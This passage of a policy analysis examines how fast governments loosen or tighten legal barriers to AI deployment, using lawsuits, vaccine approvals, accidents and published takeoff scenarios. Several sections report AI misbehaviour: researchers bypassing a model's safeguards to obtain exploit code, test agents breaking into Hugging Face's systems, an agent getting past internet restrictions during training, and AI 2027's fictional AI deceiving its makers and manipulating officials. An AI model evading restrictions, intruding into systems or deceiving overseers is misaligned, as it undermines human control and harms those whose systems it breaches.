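| New statute | Only the constitution | Rarely any |

Courts can block emergency deregulation for long only if the executive lacks the authority to do it, because then the government has to go to Congress. Such rulings often come late. If the agency only skipped a step or explained its decision badly, it can repeat the process properly, so the ruling delays it by months.

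An average would hide this pattern. Suppose opponents sue over half of all relaxations, judges suspend 40% of the ones challenged, and each suspension lasts ten months. The average delay is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 months, but four in five relaxations aren't delayed at all, and the rest are delayed ten months.

The possibility of a lawsuit can also slow adoption when no judge has suspended anything. Say an AI would save a hospital $100,000 a month for three years, and there is a 50% chance that a court will ban it after six months. If installing it costs *I* (in millions of dollars), the hospital can expect to gain

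install now: 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 − *I* = 2.1 − *I*

wait for the ruling: 0.5 × (3.0 − *I*) = 1.5 − 0.5*I*

Installing the AI immediately is profitable on average if installation costs less than $2.1 million, but if it costs more than $1.2 million, the hospital does better to wait for the ruling. A chatbot that runs in a browser costs far less than $1.2 million to install, so a lawsuit would hardly delay it. A hospital that had to rebuild its records system or retrain all of its staff might lose six months by waiting, even though the AI was legal the whole time.

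## Whether authoritarian governments override legal barriers faster

China's leaders can relax a rule without an opposition party's votes or the consent of 50 state legislatures, and they need not fear that a court will annul the change. This suggests that authoritarian governments might remove legal barriers to AI deployment sooner than democracies, which would give them an advantage in a close race.

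Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, researchers at the think tank Forethought, take seriously the possibility that authoritarian governments would override legal barriers faster than other governments. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought podcast, they discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an *industrial explosion*, a period in which robots build factories and more robots, so industry can keep growing without more human workers. They also asked whether such a regime could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to human-level AI.

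In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give two reasons why authoritarian countries might grow faster. They may be able to sustain a higher savings rate, which leaves more output to reinvest, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Only the second concerns law, but permits could matter a great deal. Excluding the time spent on permits, a new power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if one country waived permitting and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

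Davidson also worries about slow decisions. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he imagines events moving ten times faster than they do now, so that a government taking one day to decide would be like one taking ten days today.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Political scientists explain why some governments change laws faster than others by counting *veto players*, the people or bodies that must all agree before a law can change. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory, argued that laws are harder to change when there are more veto players and when their aims are further apart.

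Suppose each veto player takes a month on average to agree, and is equally likely to do so on any day until then. If *n* of them decide one after another, the change takes *n* months on average. If they all consider it at the same time, it takes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* months

A dictator would need one month. Four veto players would need four months if they acted one after another, or about two if they acted at the same time. Ten would need ten months one after another, or about three at the same time.

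Refusals matter more than these delays. If four veto players in a democracy each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, the change has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of passing. A dictator with the same chance of refusing would allow it 90% of the time. But a dictator with a 50% chance of refusing would be less likely to relax the rule than the democracy. A government with few veto players can act quickly once its leader wants a change, but the leader may not want it.

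China's government can suspend its own laws. In August 2013 the Standing Committee of the national legislature suspended parts of three laws on foreign investment in Shanghai's new free-trade zone, which opened a month later. Since 2018, hospitals in a medical zone on the island of Hainan have been able to import devices that the national regulator has not approved, if the provincial government agrees. A similar zone would be an obvious place to try an AI doctor. Still, Chinese leaders don't decide everything themselves. Ministries and provinces have the same rank, so neither can simply give the other orders, and a minor official may see more danger in approving a risky product than in delaying a decision.

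### The vaccine race of 2020

COVID-19 vaccines allow a rough comparison, because many governments faced the same disease at the same time. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The table shows the number of days from then until each permission.

| Permission | Date in 2020 | Days elapsed | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, for its military | 25 June | 147 | Early trials with about 600 volunteers, too small to measure protection |
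| Russia | 11 August | 194 | Early trials with 76 volunteers |
| United Kingdom | 2 December | 307 | A trial with about 43,000 participants, which showed 95% protection |
| United States | 11 December | 316 | The same trial |
| European Union | 21 December | 326 | The same trial |
| China, for the general public | 30 December | 335 | Large trials abroad; the maker reported 79% protection but few details |

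China and Russia approved vaccines months before the others because they accepted evidence that the others would not. Neither government knew at the time whether its vaccine protected anyone. Russia's seems to have worked, since a later trial found it 91.6% effective, although outside scientists questioned the data. The Chinese military's vaccine was less effective, at about 58%.

If the comparison includes only vaccines with results from large trials, China comes last, partly because it had so few infections that its companies had to run their trials in other countries. Democracies sometimes accept weak evidence too. India approved a domestic vaccine, Covaxin, on 3 January 2021, two months before its maker had any results on how well it worked.

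Russia's early permission also saved very little time. Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, 116 days after the permission and only three days before the United Kingdom, which gave its first injection six days after granting permission. Russian factories struggled to produce enough doses, and many people didn't want them. In a February 2021 poll by the independent Levada Center, 62% of Russians said they would not take the vaccine. By the end of June, about one in six Russians had received a dose, compared with two in three people in the United Kingdom.

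Production would delay an AI system less than a vaccine, which has to be made in a factory. But doctors might be just as wary of an AI that their government had approved after a test on 76 patients.

### What the cross-country studies measure

Most larger studies of the pandemic examine how fast governments imposed restrictions. Imposing restrictions is the opposite of relaxing a rule, but both depend on many of the same veto players. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found in 2020 that among the mostly rich members of the OECD, countries with stronger democratic institutions reacted more slowly but were more influenced by what other countries did. Nearly all OECD members are democracies, so the study provides little evidence about dictatorships.

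Carl Benedikt Frey, Chinchih Chen and Giorgio Presidente compared 111 countries in the same year. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but equally strict rules reduced travel about 20% more in democracies. As with Russia's vaccine, a government order did not guarantee that people would act on it.

Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) ran the closest test of Davidson and MacAskill's claim in *Regimes and Industrialization*. They measured industry by rail freight, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and manufacturing's share of GDP in up to 181 countries, with some data going back to 1816. They compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for income, population and worldwide trends. They measured democracy by adding up a country's past levels of democracy, counting older years slightly less, because a railway or a power plant can affect industry for decades.

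If one of two harsh autocracies became about as democratic as Britain was in the 1950s and stayed so for ten years, Gerring and colleagues' model predicts that 15 years after the transition, the country that remained autocratic would have about 49% more rail freight and 24% more iron and steel. Manufacturing's share of its GDP would be about three percentage points higher. The link between regime type and energy consumption was statistically the strongest of the four. The rail estimate is very imprecise, and the steel result could be due to chance.

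Gerring and colleagues offer one explanation that is close to the veto-player argument. New factories and railways displace people, and an autocrat can seize their land and arrest those who protest. A democratic government may have to buy the land from thousands of owners and fight some of them in court. But autocrats may also want heavy industry more, because it rewards a small elite and supplies the army, and they can hold down wages. The study can't show how much of the difference comes from overriding the law, and it doesn't measure how long any rule took to change.

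More industry does not necessarily make a country richer. Mao tried to industrialize China rapidly in the Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine. The UnPopulist's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* reports that autocracies have no advantage in median growth rates across countries. The commentator Liao blames early democracy for giving too many groups a veto over industrial investment, but concedes in *Industrialization Before Liberal Democracy, Part I* that many authoritarian states have "repression without construction".

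### Rules that authoritarian governments keep

China kept its zero-Covid policy long after other countries had given up similar ones. New Zealand's government announced in October 2021 that it would stop trying to eliminate the virus. China continued lockdowns and mass testing for another 14 months, although the Omicron variant had made them much harder to sustain. Protests spread after a deadly fire in Ürümqi on 24 November 2022, and the government dropped most of the policy 13 days after the fire. A forecaster who looked only at those 13 days would overestimate how quickly China relaxes rules.

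China also did not approve the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for its general population, although that vaccine protected people better than the Chinese ones. A government that wanted its own companies to lead in AI might similarly approve their systems within days and keep better foreign ones out for years.

China is stricter than the United States about some uses of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without seeking government approval. Baidu presented its rival, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, 168 days later. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register, and officials check how the models answer political questions. The process doesn't keep many companies out, since the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China has since added rules on human-like AI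 services.

Chinese medical rules are also strict. In 2022 the health authorities banned AI from automatically generating prescriptions in online medicine, whereas Utah now allows this in its pilots. The government also worries about jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration decision that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job.

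Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes a "king's dilemma", in which tight control holds back innovation but loosening it puts the ruler's power at risk. China's leaders have responded by keeping political control and opening the economy selectively. According to Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 destroyed a lot of wealth, and the government has eased up considerably since 2023. Asialink sees this as a balance between economic goals and the regime's survival.

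AI could change that balance in either direction. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because police cannot threaten software into obedience and workers who lose their jobs may turn against the regime. A ruler who believed this would keep many barriers in place. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that dictators now depend on officials and soldiers who might desert them, and that loyal AI systems could replace both. A ruler who believed that would lift barriers for the police and the army first, and might never lift them for the public.

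### How much democracies differ

The British regulator authorized the Pfizer vaccine 19 days before the EU did, although the United Kingdom was still following EU rules. Those rules let any country authorize a medicine temporarily in an emergency, as Britain did, but the member states had agreed to wait for a joint decision.

Licensing shows a bigger difference. In March 2020, the United Kingdom's General Medical Council temporarily registered, in one step for the whole country, more than 11,000 doctors who had recently left the profession. In the United States, governors had to waive licensing rules state by state. All of these governments are elected, so elections cannot explain why some were faster.

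Federalism delays nationwide changes but can speed up the first use of AI, since only one state has to allow it. AI doctors may therefore start treating patients in the United States before they do in China, but still take years to reach all 50 states. China could well start later but expand nationwide quickly.

A coalition government adds veto players too, since each party can block a bill or bring the government down. Germany's three-party coalition still passed the LNG Acceleration Act within 97 days of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The parties disagreed about much else, but all feared a winter without gas. This fits Tsebelis's theory, in which extra veto players add little delay if they want the same thing.

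### A race between the United States and China

Which country benefits from a faster legal system depends on what the race is about. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American production statistics to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Most of its workers would be robots in factories, in mines and on building sites, so its growth would not depend on whether AI may replace doctors or lawyers. The legal barriers that could slow it would be permits for land, power plants and factories. China's strict rules on chatbots and prescriptions would therefore hardly slow its growth, and its ability to override local objections would help a great deal.

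If two countries could otherwise grow equally fast, and one starts *T* years later because of its laws, the other's automated industry will be 2^(*T*/*d*) times as large, where *d* is the doubling time in years. Early growth would be slower than one doubling a year, because most of the factories and robots would not exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. The table uses both rates, with two delays from earlier cases and a two-year delay:

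| Extra legal delay | Faster country's lead if output doubles every 4 years | Lead if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 97 days (Germany's LNG Act) | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 559 days (the unfinished fight over US state AI laws) | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Two years | 1.4 times | 4 times |

The slower country's government would therefore feel little pressure at first. If it waited until the gap appeared in industrial statistics, the country might already be far behind.

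But the lead might not last. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that lagging countries may keep up by copying technology. Even if the United States led in AI, he expects most manufacturing to happen abroad by default, because most factories and workers are there and American AI companies would compete to sell to those factories. Trade could also help a country with slow permitting, which could buy robots from a faster one. Davidson calls the spread of technology the most uncertain part of his analysis.

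Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-out but could hardly stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would move to the next, and if the United States banned them while China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. That prospect would give supporters of looser permitting a strong argument in Congress, but the same veto players could still block a bill.

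The vaccine race shows how regulators respond when another country gets ahead. After the British authorization, Germany's health minister pressed for a faster European decision, and the European Medicines Agency moved its meeting from 29 to 21 December, citing new data from the companies. In Washington, the president's chief of staff reportedly told the head of the FDA to authorize the vaccine by the end of 11 December or resign. The FDA's head disputed that account, but the authorization came that evening. In both places the pressure seems to have sped up the decision by days rather than months. The regulators already had the results of a 43,000-person trial, so they could hurry without lowering their standards much. If China approved an AI doctor first, the FDA might have no comparable trial to review.

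## When a crisis caused by AI tightens the rules

In most of the emergencies covered so far, governments relaxed a rule to bring a remedy into use, such as vaccines against a virus or floating terminals to import gas in place of Russian supplies. In a fast takeoff, people may instead see AI as the cause of the emergency. For example, if AI agents had just frozen a large bank's payments, few politicians would want to let AI agents prescribe drugs.

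A crisis caused by AI could lead a government to tighten the rules, which is the main reason to distrust forecasts based on wars and pandemics. Those cases suggest how fast a government can act, but not whether it will loosen or tighten the rules when the public blames AI for the crisis.

### Accidents that led to stricter rules

| Trigger | First restriction | Days | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
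| US press report on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | New drug law, 10 October 1962 | 87 | The law is still in force |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 11 March 2011 | Germany shuts its seven oldest reactors, 15 March 2011 | 4 | A law of August 2011 closed them for good |
| Second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, 10 March 2019 | US grounding, 13 March 2019 | 3 | The grounding lasted 616 days |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits, 24 October 2023 | 22 | Cruise never resumed its driverless service |

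Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, and its maker withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more evidence. When the *Washington Post* published her story the following July, Congress already had a drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959. The bill became law 87 days after the story and 318 days after the German withdrawal. It newly required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so this requirement had little to do with the scandal. An AI accident might likewise help pass whatever AI bill was ready.

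Germany had extended the lives of its reactors only months before the Fukushima accident, but its phase-out law took effect 148 days after it. In 2013 a court ruled that officials had unlawfully shut one plant because they had not consulted its operator, but by then the phase-out law had closed it. In 2022 the government rushed through the LNG Acceleration Act but kept the last three reactors running only three and a half months longer than planned. A rule adopted after an accident can therefore survive a later emergency in which the government relaxes many other rules.

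Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. After the first, American regulators only told pilots how to handle the fault. They grounded the plane 135 days after that crash, and three days after the second. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, but did not clear it to fly again until December 2021, a year after the United States had. A government with few veto players can evidently tighten a rule quickly and still be slow to relax it.

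Cruise is the closest of these precedents to AI deployment in general. California restricted only Cruise, and its rival Waymo kept driving in San Francisco. Germany closed all its reactors, although none of them had failed. How widely a restriction applies depends on whether people blame one product, one company or the whole technology.

In three cases where officials already had the power to act, they took 3, 4 and 22 days to impose a restriction. Comparable relaxations in past crises took a median of 11 days, so governments seem to tighten rules at least as fast as they relax them. But these cases are famous because somebody acted, and many accidents lead to no new rule.

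### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which was for selected partners in cyber defence, had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

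Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it came from the Commerce Department. The department used export controls, which it could impose without a vote in Congress or public consultation.

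In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in a statute. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

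The order lasted 18 days. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 days, while the public regained Fable 5 after 19, so strategic users came first here too. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. No statute requires government approval of such models, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

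The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI did so, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". For a few weeks, the United States had, without a law, something like a licensing system for the most advanced AI models.

Suspensions this short would do little to slow the spread of AI. If a model runs for an average of *T* days between suspensions that last *S* days each, it is available for this share of the time:

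availability = *T* / (*T* + *S*)

With six months of operation between suspensions, the model would be available 91% of the time if each suspension lasted 18 days, and 23% of the time if each lasted as long as the grounding of the 737 MAX. Users can also switch to another model, as they could in June, when the order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The Fable 5 order came before anyone had reported serious harm. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The responses in the United States ranged from a bill to voluntary promises:

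| Response | Who acted | Days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Two members of the House | 2 | Still in committee in late November |
| Announcement of a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI | 28 | OpenAI resumed the training |
| White House Accord | The president and six companies | 70 | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December |

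The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. In September the Senate blocked another shutdown bill, by Republican John Kennedy, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

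Companies acted sooner than Congress. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that one of the company's agents got past the internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September, and that within five days OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. A company can pause without anyone's permission, but it can also resume whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to stop.

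WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have copied California's 2025 law, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. These laws add costs for developers but don't stop a hospital or a bank from using AI. No single accident triggered them, so they have no lag to compare with those in the tables.

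Several bills in Congress would restrict companies' use of their own AI for research, which has so far faced almost no legal barriers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend even the internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The version that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking would add audits of AI systems that help build new ones, as Lau and colleagues report. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence exists, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

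Barriers of this kind could slow the takeoff itself, whereas licensing laws mostly delay its effects on patients and clients. These barriers would also be harder to enforce than licensing laws, because officials can detect an AI doctor in a clinic more easily than an AI researcher in a laboratory.

A crisis will not lead to restrictions on AI unless people agree that AI caused it. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Giella reports that officials concluded the outages were not a cyberattack, and Vice President Vance said he did not see a crisis coming. Investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed or a reactor overheated, but tracing a failure across several companies' software may take months, and by then the political pressure for restrictions may have faded.

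### The pressure against new restrictions

President Trump has refused to slow AI down, even though the heads of leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. His administration also opposes state restrictions. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that an AI safety bill there was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

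The White House Accord of 29 September is the administration's main answer to the summer's incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The six signatories have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government can't punish a company that misses these dates. But Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), expects such promises to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A victim's lawyer could cite a missing audit as evidence of negligence.

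Before the midterm elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That many Republicans could plausibly support a narrow safety bill after a disaster, but they are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI. WilmerHale expects that a major cyberattack carried out with AI could speed up legislation and make more sweeping bills possible.

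Both parties fear China. In a Senate debate in Iowa, the Republican said the United States must not let China win the AI race and the Democrat said it should not cede ground, according to *Washington's China tech race meets reality*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This fear can loosen rules, but it has also produced bipartisan support for tighter limits on selling AI chips to China. In a race, a government may allow more AI at home while restricting what foreigners can use.

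### Whether dropping safeguards brings security

The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), disputes the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

- **A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for this. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
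- **Safety rules slow innovation a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and cites research on environmental rules which found small effects on competitiveness.
- **A faster country is a safer one.** He replies that without safeguards, AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then biological weapons. In the long term, countries would race to deploy AI systems that nobody can control.

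"Mutually Assured Deregulation" argues that if both rivals drop their safeguards, neither gains much of a lead, and both have to live with more dangerous AI.

Abiri's first reply is less convincing for a fast takeoff than for ordinary competition. If time horizons double every four months, a country with a six-month lead has models with horizons 2.8 times as long as its rival's. The lead might last only months, but so might the takeoff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a big enough lead over China to slow down for safety at the most dangerous point. On this view, rules that use up the lead early make the later stages riskier.

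Others believe that delay itself kills people. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. The two older precedents provide better evidence for this kind of claim. Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics reply that the fall began before the law and happened in other countries too. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that the extra pollution, mostly from coal plants, killed about 1,100 people a year.

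The two sides are often talking about different rules. Abiri's argument is strongest for safeguards against misuse and loss of control, such as testing models before release or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A country that drops these safeguards is exposed to its own unsafe AI whatever China does. His argument gives little reason to keep a licensing law that stops a well-tested AI from renewing a prescription. A government could fully accept it and still relax most of the barriers that delay civilian use. After an AI disaster, though, politicians may not distinguish between these two kinds of rules.

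### Job losses

Mass unemployment caused by AI would put pressure on governments more gradually than a sudden disaster, because people wouldn't all notice it at once. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that competition from China eliminated at least two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The first broad American tariffs on Chinese goods came in 2018, over 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. AI could destroy jobs much faster than imports did, but the political response would probably still be slower than after a plane crash.

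Many Americans favour protecting jobs from automation in principle. In Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), 58% said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if they are better and cheaper. WilmerHale reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses in 2026. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so some voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Voters approved roughly 40 local measures to restrict data centres, although Trump had warned at a rally in Ohio that rejected data centres would "go to China".

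Voters may still care more about growth than about AI. In an October Pew survey cited in Zhou (2026), *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?*, 84% of registered voters named the economy as a top consideration, compared with 44% for AI. If a recession had several causes and AI seemed likely to bring a recovery, a president could present looser rules as the way to create jobs.

The bills in Congress would mostly help workers rather than limit AI. Crowell & Moring describe a proposal from Senator Mark Warner for a fund to pay for retraining and for grants to employers who keep their staff, and a bill to set up a commission on how the labour market is changing. California has gone further and banned employers from letting AI alone decide whom to fire, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. But the ban doesn't protect workers from automation, since a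 human manager can still decide to replace them with AI.

Stronger protection has come where workers were organised and could see which machine would replace them. American east coast dockworkers have a contract that bars fully automated terminals until 2030. In December 2024 Trump publicly supported their opposition to automation, so his refusal to slow AI does not mean he will always side with employers. Truck drivers had less success. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both bills.

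Demands for protection are therefore most likely when AI replaces one well-organised occupation while the rest of the economy is growing, because the workers know who is to blame and the public can afford to help them. In a general slump, governments will probably put growth first and compensate the unemployed with money, as they did in 2020. In either case, doctors and lawyers are in a stronger position than dockworkers or drivers, because licensing laws already protect their work and they only need to stop legislatures from changing those laws.

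## What published takeoff scenarios assume about the law

Anyone who writes a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff has to decide which laws survive it. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a takeoff almost month by month and has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* forecasts a similar takeoff. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes five futures with two endings each. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect no takeoff and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread.

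| Scenario | Rule that falls | Rule that holds or is new | Trigger | Time from the key AI milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Red tape on factories and laboratories in special zones | Approval of new medicines | Fear of Chinese weapons | About six months after superintelligence |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Smaller AI companies' control of their own data centres | Approval of new medicines, with AI helping the FDA | Signs that an AI is deceiving its makers, and fear of losing the lead | Within months of an AI that outdoes human AI researchers |
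| *Situational Awareness* | Barriers to military production | Rules that doctors and lawyers must be human | Military competition | No date |
| CFG, "A bright winter" | None | Bans on AI diagnosis in some regions | None | No such milestone |
| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | None | A new ban on publishing powerful models | A wave of AI hacking | Up to six months after hackers get an unrestricted model |
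| *AI 2040* | None | New limits on large computing clusters | A deal between the US and China | Before superintelligence, which the deal delays from 2030 to 2040 |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | None suddenly | Safety rules in high-stakes work | None | Decades |

### Factories before medicines

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by December. The public gets the superintelligent model, Agent-5, by mid-2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) shows that it would refuse malicious requests. No federal law requires a safety case, so this delay of about six months seems to come from the company and its government overseers rather than a legal barrier.

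In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones where an AI plans production and officials waive red tape. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. Medicines take longer to deploy. New ones arrive every week, but the FDA reviews them at a speed that the scenario calls unprecedented and "still excruciatingly slow".

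The scenario doesn't explain why the FDA stays slow even though Agent-5 advises most senior officials. The most likely reason is that clinical trials take time. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over two years takes at least two years, no matter how capable the AI that designed the drug.

The FDA detail also concerns drugs that AI helped to invent, not AI systems that treat patients. The main text never mentions professional licences, although by July 2027 in the scenario, startups are promising to disrupt almost every white-collar profession. A reader can't tell whether an AI doctor would still need a human signature in 2028.

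Aschenbrenner writes that "arcane regulation" might keep AI from replacing doctors and lawyers even when it is much better at their jobs, and that society would probably resist the spread of robot factories. But he expects explosive industrial growth wherever people remove such barriers, and thinks competition might force governments to remove them for military production. That is a reason to expect barriers to military production to fall before others, which is consistent with how the United States has treated military and civilian AI so far. He doesn't say which legal instrument a government would use or how long it would need.

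Aschenbrenner is more specific about electricity for data centres. He says permits, utility regulation and environmental review make projects that should take a few years last a decade or more, and he warns that companies may build in Middle Eastern autocracies instead. This is an argument for changing the rules, but it doesn't show that Congress would change them in time.

### Who would sign the waiver

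The American zones in *AI 2027* would need a legal basis, which the story leaves out. The United States already has foreign-trade zones, but they mainly reduce or postpone customs duties. A president can't suspend pollution limits, building codes or labour law in an area just by designating it a special zone.

The closest American precedent is probably the REAL ID Act of 2005. It lets the homeland security secretary waive any legal requirement that would slow the construction of barriers at the border. Opponents can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds, and only within 60 days. A similar clause for robot factories would take only a few lines, but Congress would have to pass it.

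IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a milder version called "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits for data centres and power plants and require AI companies to invest in security in return. IFP suggests using federal land, where local governments have less control. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres. A data centre on federal land needs much less new law than a zone full of factories, laboratories and migrant workers.

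In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks a memo in October 2027 saying that OpenBrain's latest model may be working against the company. Members of Congress issue subpoenas, and many say that stopping AI is their top priority. The scenario mentions no new law before superintelligence arrives two months later. The lack of a new law is realistic, since even the drug law that followed the thalidomide story took 87 days.

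It is less clear why the same Congress would accept the zones in 2028. In the story, Agent-5 wins politicians over by giving them excellent advice and arranging favours between them. *AI 2027* claims that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. But real lobbyists, with the White House on their side, have failed to get Congress to override state AI laws. A credible military threat could change enough votes, as it did in December 1941, but then Congress would accept the zones because of the threat, and the lobbying would matter much less.

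The assumption is more plausible for China, which has already suspended national laws in Shanghai's free-trade zone. In the story, both countries create zones in the same period, but China could well create its zones months earlier.

No judge appears in the race ending either. American courts first ruled against the steel seizure and the 2025 tariffs within two months, so a court could rule against a zone based on a strained reading of an emergency power before its first factory was finished. The builders might keep working during an appeal, but investors would have to risk trillions of dollars on the outcome.

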